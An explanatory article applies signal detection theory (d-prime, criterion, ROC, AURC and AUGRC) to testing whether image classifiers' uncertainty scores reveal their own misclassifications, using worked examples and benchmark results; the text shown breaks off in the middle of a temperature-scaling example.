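# Using signal detection theory to test whether a classifier's uncertainty reveals its errors

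## What does it mean for a classifier's uncertainty to signal its errors?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as scans into healthy or diseased, or patches of a camera image into pedestrian or car. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and besides the label they output numbers from which an engineer can compute an uncertainty score. This score can serve as an alarm. When it is high, the system around the classifier can treat the label as unreliable and do something safer, such as braking early or handing the case to a person. The alarm is useful only if the score tends to be higher when the label is wrong, and the way engineers train networks doesn't guarantee that.

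Signal detection theory, a statistical theory from the 1950s, offers a way to test whether a classifier's uncertainty signals its errors. It describes an observer who must decide from noisy evidence whether a signal is present. The observer's success rate depends on both how well the evidence separates signal from no signal (sensitivity) and how much evidence the observer demands before answering yes (the criterion). The theory measures these two separately. When a classifier's uncertainty is used as an alarm for errors, the signal is a wrong prediction, the evidence is the uncertainty number, and the criterion is the threshold at which the alarm goes off.

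### Uncertainty scores

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, give the case of a self-driving car that should lean on its other sensors, or raise an alarm, when its network cannot confidently identify an obstruction. Suppose the car's software cuts out a patch around each object ahead and classifies it as pedestrian, cyclist, car or pole. The network's last layer produces one real number per class, the logit z. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

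p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Now take someone pushing a bicycle across the road at dusk, with made-up logits of 2.0, 1.5, 0 and −0.5. Softmax gives 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.33 for cyclist, 0.07 for car and 0.05 for pole, so the label is "pedestrian". A person standing on the pavement at noon might produce logits of 6, 1, 0 and −1, which puts 0.99 on pedestrian. The label is the same, but there is a lot less doubt about it. Four common scores put a number on the difference:

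| Score | Computation | Dusk | Noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the highest probability | 1 − max p_k | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k log p_k | 1.03 | 0.06 |
| Logit margin | highest logit minus the runner-up | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | share of separately trained networks that dissent from the majority label | 0.4 (two of five) | 0 (none of five) |

An uncertainty score is higher when the classifier is less sure. Unlike the other three measures, the margin is smaller when the classifier is less sure, so flipping its sign turns it into an uncertainty score. Confidence is the uncertainty score with its order reversed. The ensemble takes more computation than the other three measures because every object has to go through several networks instead of one.

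These scores can rank two objects in opposite orders of uncertainty. Suppose a classifier splits its probability almost evenly between pedestrian and cyclist for one object, with almost nothing on car and pole. The highest probability is 0.50 and the entropy is about 0.69. For a second object, it gives pedestrian 0.55 and each of the other classes 0.15, so the entropy is 1.18. The first object is more uncertain by one minus the highest probability, but less uncertain by entropy.

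In practice this seems to matter little. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, and used AUROC to measure how well each score ranked the network's errors above its correct answers. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction (0.5 is random ranking, 1 is perfect). One minus the highest probability reached 0.9230 and entropy 0.9233. A more complex score, the distance between an image's internal representation and the average for its predicted class, reached 0.8224. This is one network trained once, but larger comparisons give similar results. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran 201 evaluations of a score that checks whether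 the prediction survives small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. On clean data it detected errors less well than the highest softmax probability in every family of models, and for one family they put the extra computation at 8 to 15 times.

So the scores that take little compute are hard to beat, but they may still not be good enough. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that the highest probability is a single number from the network's output, and that objects can get the same number even when they differ a good deal in the network's internal features. If one of those objects gets a wrong label with a probability of 0.99, a system that automatically accepts confident predictions will accept the wrong label.

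### The classifier's task and the alarm's task

There are two tasks here, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, introduces the theory with a foggy street: you hear what might be footsteps, see a vague outline, and have to decide whether someone is coming. That is a type 1 task, a judgment about the world. Once you have answered, somebody can ask how likely it is that your answer was right. That is a type 2 task, a judgment about your own judgment. For the car, labelling the object "pedestrian" is type 1, and separating the correct labels from the wrong ones is type 2. (The names have nothing to do with the type I and type II errors of hypothesis testing.)

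Whether there is a person in the fog doesn't depend on who is looking, but in the type 2 task the signal is a wrong prediction, which depends on the classifier. One network may misclassify the bicycle at dusk while its successor gets it right. Retraining the classifier therefore changes which objects count as signals, even if the road stays the same.

With a threshold in place, every prediction falls into one of four cells. Gogulapati's test set of 10,000 images contained 708 errors. At a threshold on entropy that he had chosen on separate images to keep the error rate among accepted predictions under 5%, the system accepted 84.82% of the images, and 2.05% of those were wrong. Subtraction gives the rest:

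| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | Hit: 534 | Miss: 174 |
| Correct prediction | False alarm: 984 | Correct rejection: 8,308 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong predictions that the alarm flags, here 534 of 708, or 75%. The miss rate is the remaining 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct predictions that the alarm flags, here 984 of 9,292, or about 11%. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

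Some other quantities depend on how common errors are. The error rate before any flagging is 7.08%. Coverage, the share of predictions that the system accepts, is 84.82%, and the residual error among those is 2.05%. Almost two thirds of the alarms are false, even though only one correct prediction in nine triggers an alarm, because correct predictions outnumber wrong ones by thirteen to one.

In a car, false alarms and misses have very different consequences. A false alarm means the car brakes unnecessarily, which is annoying and occasionally dangerous if someone is close behind. A miss could mean that the car has labelled a cyclist as a pole and plans its path as if the cyclist will stay still. This is a good reason to treat errors as the signal, since a "miss" is then the event a safety engineer most wants to prevent. Gogulapati also treats errors as the positive class.

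Psychologists usually use the opposite convention. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a review of ways to score people's judgments of their own accuracy, defines a type 2 hit as a correct answer given with high confidence and a type 2 false alarm as a wrong answer given with high confidence. Its hit is a correct rejection in the table above, so its hit rate is one minus the false alarm rate used here. Its false alarm is a miss in the table, so its false alarm rate is one minus the hit rate used here. The AUROC is the same under both conventions, but many other measures are not, so it is worth checking which convention a paper follows before comparing results.

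### How two fields arrived at the same problem

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar, where an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. Landy traces it to two 1954 papers, one by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox and the other by Van Meter and Middleton. In the same year Tanner and Swets applied it to human vision, and it became the standard tool of psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. In 1959 Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner distinguished two types of ROC curve, with type 2 describing an observer who rates their own answers. In 2003 Galvin and colleagues derived the type 2 distributions from the type 1 model and found that they are not the bell curves that the textbook version of the theory assumes.

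Machine learning came to this question separately, through work on classifiers that can decline to answer. Chow studied this "reject option" in pattern recognition and worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections. Geifman and El-Yaniv later applied it to deep networks. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) is closest to the type 2 task. Hendrycks and Gimpel took trained classifiers for images, text and speech, split the test examples into those classified correctly and incorrectly, and tested how well the highest softmax probability alone separated the two groups. They cited work on evaluating classifiers as their source for the ROC curve. They named the problem "error and success prediction". It has since also been called misclassification detection and failure prediction, and it is closely related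 to selective classification.

The split vocabulary makes related methods harder to recognize. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) complain that one group measured language models' confidence with a method closely related to an established psychological one but gave it a new name, which hid the connection between the fields.

### Why good calibration is not error detection

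Much of the machine-learning work on confidence is about a different property, calibration. A classifier is calibrated if a share p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For example, 70% of the objects it labels with 70% confidence should have the right label. Calibration isn't enough to make uncertainty work as an alarm for errors, as two extreme cases show.

Suppose a classifier assigns 90% confidence to every object and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't signal its errors, because every object has the same score and any threshold flags all of them or none. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives a more extreme example, a perfectly calibrated model that outputs 0.25 for each of four equally common classes regardless of the input.

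Servajean and Servajean give the reverse case, in which a classifier assigns 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. The classifier is very poorly calibrated, since its answers at 99% are never right. Yet flagging every answer below 99.5% catches every error with no false alarms.

We can compare the two classifiers by their Brier scores, assuming that the 100/99 classifier is also right 90% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Fleming and Lau give its standard decomposition as the variance of the outcomes, plus a calibration term for the mismatch between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, minus a resolution term for how much accuracy varies between levels.

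| | Always 90% | 100% if correct, 99% if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of outcomes | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Calibration term (lower is better) | 0 | 0.098 |
| Resolution term (higher is better) | 0 | 0.090 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The classifier whose uncertainty signals none of its errors gets the better Brier score, so anyone choosing between these classifiers on that score would pick it.

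An engineer can calibrate the 100/99 classifier by replacing 99% with 0%, and it remains a perfect detector of its errors. Changing the constant classifier's score can't make it detect errors, because every answer would still get the same score. Calibration is useful too, because if answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, a designer can weigh the chance of an error against its consequences, which a ranking alone doesn't allow.

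Real networks fall between these extremes, though the early evidence was closer to the overconfident one. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, average confidence on wrong answers was 86% for handwritten digits, 80% for CIFAR-10 and 66% for CIFAR-100, a harder version with a hundred classes. Read as probabilities of being correct, those figures are far too high. But average confidence on correct answers was higher still, and the AUROCs were 0.97, 0.93 and 0.87.

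Zhu and colleagues then found that improving calibration often makes error detection worse. Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.14 to 2.97 percentage points for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, but it also lowered the AUROC for errors from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full probability on the right class, lowered the AUROC to 0.819. The researchers argue that such methods reduce overconfidence partly by lowering confidence on correct answers, which makes those answers harder to tell apart from errors. Focal loss, however, which gives less weight to easy examples during training, reduced the calibration gap to 1.60 points on the same network and left the AUROC about the same. On CIFAR-100, most of the drops in AUROC were only about 0.01 or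 0.02.

Temperature scaling, the most popular repair after training, can also change how predictions rank by highest probability when there are more than two classes. It divides all the logits by one constant, chosen on held-out data. Kalita and Singh describe it as leaving the ranking unchanged, but that is guaranteed only with two classes. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the car's object at 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 to about 0.39 on its top class but leaves the near-even split between pedestrian and cyclist close to 0.50, which reverses the order of the two objects. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling slightly worsened error detection overall when they fitted the constant on held-out data, and gave a negligible gain even when they fitted it on the test set itself.

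## How is an error-detection ROC curve built, and what does it leave out?

An ROC curve depends only on the order in which a score ranks the predictions, so a repair like temperature scaling, which can change that order, can also change the curve. Because only the order matters, you can draw the curve by hand from a short sorted list. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions. Six are correct, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Four are wrong, with confidences of 0.96, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.55. An alarm that flags low-confidence predictions easily catches the two errors at the bottom of the list, but the error at 0.96 has a higher confidence than four of the correct predictions.

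### From ten predictions to a curve

The curve starts at a threshold where the alarm flags nothing, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate are both zero. The threshold then moves so that the alarm flags one more prediction at a time, least confident first. Flagging one of the four errors raises the hit rate by a quarter, and flagging one of the six correct predictions raises the false alarm rate by a sixth.

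| Alarm flags confidences up to | Newly flagged | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | correct | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | correct | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | correct | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | correct | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.96 | wrong | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.97 | correct | 1 | 0.83 |
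| 0.99 | correct | 1 | 1 |

These points form a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right when the hit rate is on the vertical axis and the false alarm rate is on the horizontal axis. The curve would go straight up and then straight across for a perfect score, and would stay near the diagonal for a score unrelated to correctness.

The area under the staircase is the sum of six columns, one for each correct prediction. Each column is a sixth wide, and its height is the share of errors the alarm has flagged before reaching that prediction. The column for the correct prediction at 0.70 has height 2/4, because two of the four errors have lower confidence. The six heights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1, which add up to 4.5, so the area is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

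Counting pairs gives the same AUROC. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a correct prediction with a wrong one, and the wrong one has lower confidence in 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 18 of them, so the AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75. In the other six pairs, the wrong prediction has higher confidence. The error at 0.96 accounts for four of these pairs and the error at 0.85 for two.

When the two predictions in a pair have exactly the same score, the usual rule is to count the pair as half right, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) does. Ties can seriously distort the AUROC. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) noticed that computers often round a softmax probability very close to one to exactly one, which loses the order among the most confident predictions. For a vision transformer (a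 type of image network) on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for errors was 0.949 when they computed the softmax with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with the standard 32 bits and 0.693 with 16. The network and its labels were the same each time. They recommend 64-bit numbers for any work that depends on ranking.

### What the curve cannot show

Rescaling the uncertainty score u with a strictly increasing function g does not change the ROC curve or the AUROC. A prediction has u above a threshold t exactly when it has g(u) above g(t), so the alarm flags the same predictions at g(t) as it did at t, with the same hit rate and false alarm rate.

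Rescaling the confidences can change which threshold flags the same predictions, even if the AUROC stays the same. Suppose the engineer had set the alarm to go off below a confidence of 0.75, which flags three of the ten predictions. If someone then replaces each confidence with its tenth root, the lowest rises from 0.55 to 0.94 and the alarm never goes off. The AUROC is still 0.75 because the predictions are ranked in the same order. A published curve can therefore show that a good operating point exists without showing which threshold gives it. Choosing the point also depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are.

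This only covers changes that preserve the order of the predictions. Replacing one score with another, such as the highest probability with entropy, can reorder them and so change the curve.

The curve also leaves out the error rate. The hit rate is a share of the errors and the false alarm rate is a share of the correct predictions, so neither depends on the ratio of errors to correct predictions. If we replace each of the six correct predictions with ten copies, there are 60 correct predictions and 4 wrong ones. The error rate drops from 40% to 6.25%, but every point in the table stays the same.

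What changes is the residual error, the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. With error rate e, hit rate H and false alarm rate F, it is

residual error = e(1 − H) / [e(1 − H) + (1 − e)(1 − F)]

With the threshold at 0.75, H is 1/2 and F is 1/6 for both lists. In the original list, the system accepts seven predictions, of which two (29%) are wrong. With the copies, it accepts 52, of which two (4%) are wrong. The same point on the curve could therefore be unacceptable for one car and tolerable for another, and you can't tell from the plot which case you have.

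In practice, the correct predictions added by an easier road would differ in confidence from the original ones. Suppose the 54 extra predictions had come from driving in fog, all with a confidence of 0.58. Each would be less confident than three of the four errors, and the AUROC would fall to 0.30, worse than random. So the curve is unaffected by the error rate only if the score distributions for errors and for correct predictions both stay the same. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examines this problem for comparisons between scores. One of its tests compares four scores on a single network's errors, using 1,000 photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur. The proportions of these types can vary.

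### Measures reported beside the AUROC

Because the AUROC leaves these things out, papers tend to report several other metrics with it. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), for instance, reports AURC, AUROC, FPR95 and accuracy for each method.

FPR95 is the false alarm rate at a fixed hit rate, normally 95%. It measures how many correct predictions the alarm also flags when it has to catch nearly all the errors. In the list of ten, reaching 95% means catching all four errors, which gives a false alarm rate of 67%. If a paper treats correct predictions as the positive class, as *Gatekeeper* (2025) does, FPR95 is instead the share of errors that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of the correct predictions. In the list of ten, that would be 50%.

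A precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, against recall, also called the hit rate. One common way to compute the area is to average the precision at the points where each error is first flagged. For the ten predictions, the precisions are 1, 1, 3/5 and 4/8, which average 0.78. With ten copies of each correct prediction, the average drops to 0.56, because the same false alarm rate now means ten times as many false alarms. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures in robots' tasks, favours the precision-recall area for this reason when one class is much rarer than the other. However, areas from test sets with different error rates aren't comparable. The area also depends on which class counts as positive. For the original ten predictions, it would be 0.84 with correct predictions as the positive class.

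The risk-coverage curve, which plots residual error against coverage, comes closest to showing what a system's designer wants to know. Accepting the ten predictions one by one, most confident first, gives residual errors of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 2/6, 2/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10. The curve can rise and fall, unlike the ROC curve, which never falls.

AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. In the discrete form that Gogulapati uses, it is the average of those residual errors,

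AURC = (1/N) Σ R_k

where R_k is the residual error among the k most confident predictions. For the ten predictions it is 0.239. A perfect ranking would still have an AURC of 0.113, because four of the ten predictions are wrong and a system that accepts more than six must accept some of them. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out, an inaccurate model has a high AURC even if its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. Excess AURC subtracts the perfect ranking's value, which leaves 0.126 here. Researchers disagree about whether a measure of error detection should include the classifier's accuracy at all.

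All these measures treat every error alike. If a car's classifier mistakes both a cyclist and a parked car for poles, swapping the two errors in the ranking changes none of the measures, although the first error is much more dangerous. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves this for AURC and for any other measure that uses only the sequence of right and wrong answers.

### Does AURC give confident errors too much weight?

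An accepted error affects the residual error most when the system has accepted few other predictions. The error at 0.96 is third in the list of ten, so it makes up a third of the accepted predictions when it enters, then a quarter, and so on down to a tenth. In general the error at rank k adds

(1/N) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N)

to the AURC. The error at 0.96 contributes 0.143 of the total of 0.239, or 60%, while the error at 0.55 contributes 0.010. The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. Among 10,000 predictions, an error in first place weighs about 14 times as much as an error in the middle.

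In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that this is excessive. They say the residual error suits a system with a known threshold, because it gives the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong. They think averaging it over all thresholds makes less sense, because the residual error ignores rejected predictions. They instead propose generalized risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all predictions. The area under its curve against coverage is the AUGRC. In the AUGRC, an error at the top of the confidence ranking weighs only about twice as much as one in the middle.

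The AUGRC has a simple relation to the AUROC and the accuracy a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For the ten predictions, it is 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.14. This is the chance that the first of two randomly drawn predictions is wrong and more confident than the second.

Reordering the same six correct and four wrong predictions shows how the measures come apart (C is a correct prediction, W a wrong one, most confident first):

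| Ranking | AUROC | AUGRC | AURC | Residual error at 40% coverage | Residual error at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCWCCWCCWW (original) | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.239 | 25% | 25% |
| WCCCCCCWWW | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.358 | 25% | 25% |
| CCCCWWWWCC | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.231 | 0% | 50% |

A single error at the very top raises the AURC by half, even though the score ranks the same number of pairs correctly as before. The bottom ranking orders fewer pairs correctly than the original but has a slightly better AURC. Traub and colleagues build a similar case with 20 predictions, in which a score with a lower AUROC and a less accurate classifier gets the better AURC. They consider this disqualifying because a measure should never get worse when either AUROC or accuracy improves and the other stays fixed.

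They also found it in real data. On CIFAR-10 they compared DeepGamblers, which trains a network with an option to abstain, with Monte Carlo dropout, which uses the entropy of predictions averaged over many passes with parts of the network randomly switched off. DeepGamblers was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but Monte Carlo dropout had the better AURC. The cause was a handful of DeepGamblers' 446 errors, which it had made with very high confidence. When the researchers looked at those images, they found that the labels were ambiguous or wrong. AURC may therefore penalize a classifier most heavily for confident predictions that are correct but don't match a wrong label.

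The three best of 13 scores differed between AURC and AUGRC on five of six datasets. The rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the test data 500 times. On CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers' own score went from eighth place to third with the change of measure.

Still, a designer may want a heavy penalty for confident errors. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses excess AURC because confident errors stay accepted as the threshold gets stricter. In that study, the two measures' rankings also agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. In the table above, if a system accepts only the most confident 40% of predictions, the bottom ranking is clearly the best of the three, and AURC correctly scores it better than the original. At 80% coverage, the bottom ranking is clearly the worst, since half of the accepted predictions are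 wrong.

The formula for AUGRC also shows that, for one classifier with fixed accuracy, AUGRC ranks scores in the same order as AUROC. AUGRC adds to AUROC only when accuracy differs or when a reader wants a number in units of undetected errors. For a safety argument, the residual error at the coverage where the system will run is more useful than any of the areas under the curves.

### How plain softmax fared in the benchmarks

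The choice of measure matters less if one score is best on all of them, and in the benchmarks one score comes fairly close to that. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues tried to compare methods from four separate research fields on the same task. Methods for misclassification detection, outlier detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation were all meant to catch a classifier's failures, but researchers in each field used their own tests and mostly compared methods from within that field.

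The researchers trained classifiers on six image datasets, among them animals caught by camera traps, tissue slides, house numbers and the two CIFAR sets. They tested the scores on ordinary test images and on three kinds of changed data: corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and classes absent from training. Most of the experiments used convolutional networks (the older standard design for images), and a second set used a vision transformer. They averaged most results over five training runs and ranked the methods by AURC. Some of their results for the convolutional networks, with AURC multiplied by 1,000, were:

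| Score | Camera traps | CIFAR-100 | Tissue slides | Tissue slides, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 62.3 | 70.2 | 10.1 | 143 |
| The same, averaged over 50 dropout passes | 52.6 | 67.0 | 6.9 | 151 |
| ConfidNet (an added network that learns to predict confidence) | 143 | 72.7 | 5.0 | 132 |
| DeepGamblers | 101 | 89.8 | 4.1 | 218 |
| DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence | 95.8 | 91.3 | 33.8 | 282 |

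Their main finding was that no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. They described the softmax scores as best or close to best everywhere except on new classes, where outlier detectors did better, mainly when the new images were very different from the training data. That description is a little generous, because the tissue slides are another exception, although results there varied a lot between runs, and "softmax" includes the dropout version, which needs 50 passes through the network for each image. But the specialized methods were inconsistent. DeepGamblers had the best result in the table on slides from familiar hospitals but did much worse than plain softmax on slides from a new one.

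The choice of measure can change which method ranks higher, as it did for ConfidNet. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the dropout version of softmax on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as its inventors had reported. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so there were fewer errors to catch, and the dropout version did better on AURC. Jaeger and other researchers later argued against AURC and reran the benchmark with AUGRC. Individual rankings changed, as described above, but still no method consistently beat the softmax baseline.

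Results were much the same on medical images. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al.) compared nine scores on six datasets and found that none of the advanced ones consistently outperformed softmax. Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues in which no single score dominated on medical images under distribution shift.

In the largest recent comparison, Shin and Kim tested 20 scores on five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested them under 77 kinds and degrees of changed data, and for three of the networks they give every score's average AUROC. Using the highest softmax probability as the score gave averages of 0.854, 0.853 and 0.832. Of the 18 other existing scores, only one beat it on any of the three networks, by 0.0002. Several scores designed to detect outliers were worse than random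 at detecting errors on one of the networks.

The exception was the researchers' own score, which combines the softmax probability with a measure of how unusual the image's internal features are for its predicted class, using only the part of those features that carries little information about the class. Measured by excess AURC, this score matched or improved on softmax in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and data. The gains in average AUROC on the three networks were 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009, and were largest where softmax was weakest. The improvement looks real but small, and it was reported by the people who designed the method.

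Outlier detectors may be more useful alongside a score for likely errors than in place of one. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) gave each classifier two scores with separate thresholds, one to reject foreign images and one to reject likely errors. Adding the outlier score helped when the foreign images were very different from the training data, but barely helped when they were similar. Even these gains should be read with caution, because one of the two measures uses the pair of thresholds that performs best on the test data. On that measure, two thresholds can never do worse than one, since the extra threshold can be set to reject nothing.

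## What do d-prime and the criterion add to the ROC curve?

The area under the ROC curve summarizes an uncertainty score over all thresholds, but a working alarm uses one threshold, so it has one hit rate and one false alarm rate. Suppose one alarm catches 72.5% of a classifier's errors and flags 27% of its correct predictions, while another catches 35% and flags 5.5%. The second alarm may miss more errors because its score is worse at separating errors from correct predictions, or just because its engineer chose a stricter threshold. In the first case the engineer needs a better score, and in the second only a lower threshold.

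Signal detection theory separates the two explanations by measuring sensitivity with d-prime (d') and the criterion with c. Here d' is 1.21 for both alarms, while c is about 0 for the first and 1 for the second. So the second alarm is just stricter, if the scores have the distributions that the theory assumes.

### From two rates to two numbers

In the textbook model, the uncertainty scores of correct predictions follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of errors follow a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and mean d'. The alarm flags every score above a threshold t, which gives

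H = Φ(d' − t) and F = Φ(−t)

where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then z(H) = d' − t and z(F) = −t, and it follows that

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The second formula equals t − d'/2, the signed distance from the midpoint between the two means to the threshold. At c = 0, the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. A positive c means a strict alarm that flags few predictions, and a negative c means one that flags readily. If you treat correct predictions as the signal, as many psychologists do, d' stays the same and c changes sign.

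The AUROC follows from the same model. If you draw one error and one correct prediction at random, the difference between their scores has mean d' and standard deviation √2. The error therefore has the higher score with probability Φ(d'/√2), so

d' = √2 · z(AUROC)

An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to a d' of 0, 0.76 to a d' of 1, and 0.92 to a d' of 2. A single d' determines the whole curve, H = Φ(d' + z(F)), so one operating point is enough to predict all the others.

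The scores don't have to be Gaussian. A strictly increasing rescaling doesn't change the ROC curve, so the model only requires that some such rescaling would make both distributions Gaussian with equal standard deviations.

The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, a study of how an AI model judges earthquake damage, uses a common correction that adds half an event to each count and one case to each total:

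H = (hits + 0.5) / (errors + 1) and F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (correct predictions + 1)

In the previous section's list of ten predictions, one threshold catches two of the four errors and flags none of the six correct predictions. The corrected hit rate is 2.5/5 = 0.5 and the corrected false alarm rate is 0.5/7 = 0.07, which give a d' of 1.47. With ten copies of each correct prediction, the ROC curve is identical, but the corrected false alarm rate falls to 0.5/61 and d' rises to 2.40. So a d' that relies on a corrected zero depends heavily on the amount of data.

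### A published detector

*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) gives enough data on one alarm to apply the formulas. The network classifies virus particles for gene therapy as containing no DNA, single-stranded DNA or double-stranded DNA, and it got 51 of 310 validation samples wrong. The alarm flagged 37 of those errors (72.5%) and 70 of the 259 correct predictions (27.0%). Since z(0.725) is about 0.60 and z(0.270) about −0.61, d' is about 1.21 and c is about 0.01. The AUROC was 0.801, which gives a d' of √2 × 0.845, or about 1.20.

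They also give the gap between the mean scores of errors and correct predictions, which is 1.17 standard deviations. Unlike the other two figures, this gap would change if someone rescaled the score.

The close match between 1.21 and 1.20 looks like good evidence for equal variances, but it is very weak evidence. Here are three pairs of Gaussian distributions that all have an AUROC of 0.801:

| Standard deviations | d' where miss and false alarm rates are equal | Hit rate at 2% false alarms | False alarm rate at 95% hits |
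|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.20 | 20% | 67% |
| Errors' scores twice as spread out | 1.26 | 47% | 92% |
| Correct predictions' scores twice as spread out | 1.26 | 1% | 45% |

Converting both rates with z turns each of these ROC curves into a straight line, and changing the ratio of the standard deviations tilts that line. If the AUROC stays fixed, the line pivots near the point where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. The alarm on the virus particles operates almost exactly there, so its d' would be nearly the same whatever the tilt. Raising d' from 1.20 to 1.26 would raise the balanced hit rate from 72.5% to 73.6%, a difference too small to detect with 51 errors. When the researchers repeated the analysis with five-fold cross-validation, the hit rate was 74.6%, plus or minus 13.4 points.

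The cases differ widely away from the balanced point. To catch 95% of the errors, an engineer would have to flag 45% of the correct predictions in one case and 92% in another, but an equal-variance calculation would give 67% for both. Safety-critical alarms often have to operate at such uneven points, so extrapolating from a single d' is risky.

### Moving the threshold

The main appeal of the theory is that sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c) can change independently. According to *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), in experiments with people, changing the payoffs for different answers should move only c, while degrading the stimulus should lower only d'.

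For a classifier's alarm, the simplest change is to move the threshold. This alters no label and no score, so the ROC curve can't change. A d' calculated from one point on the curve stays the same only if the equal-variance model holds. Das and colleagues report the share of samples flagged and the residual error at four thresholds, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| Share flagged | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
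|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.8% | 62.7% | 19.7% | 1.18 | 0.26 |
| 34.5% | 72.5% | 27.0% | 1.21 | 0.01 |
| 41.3% | 80.4% | 33.6% | 1.28 | −0.22 |
| 50.0% | 88.2% | 42.5% | 1.38 | −0.50 |

The criterion falls by 0.76 while d' rises by 0.20, which is fairly close to the ideal. We would expect d' to rise if the scores of correct predictions were more spread out than those of errors, but with only 51 errors, the rise could also be due to chance.

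### Rescaling the logits

Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T, also seems to move only the criterion. It never changes the predicted label, because the largest logit stays the largest. With two classes, it doesn't change the ranking of inputs by confidence either, because the higher probability is 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)), which increases with the margin m between the two logits at every temperature.

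With more classes the ranking can change, as it did for the car's two objects at a temperature of 2. A temperature below 1 can change it too. Here are two inputs in a problem with four classes:

| Logits | Highest probability at T = 1 | Highest probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.8, −10, −10 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

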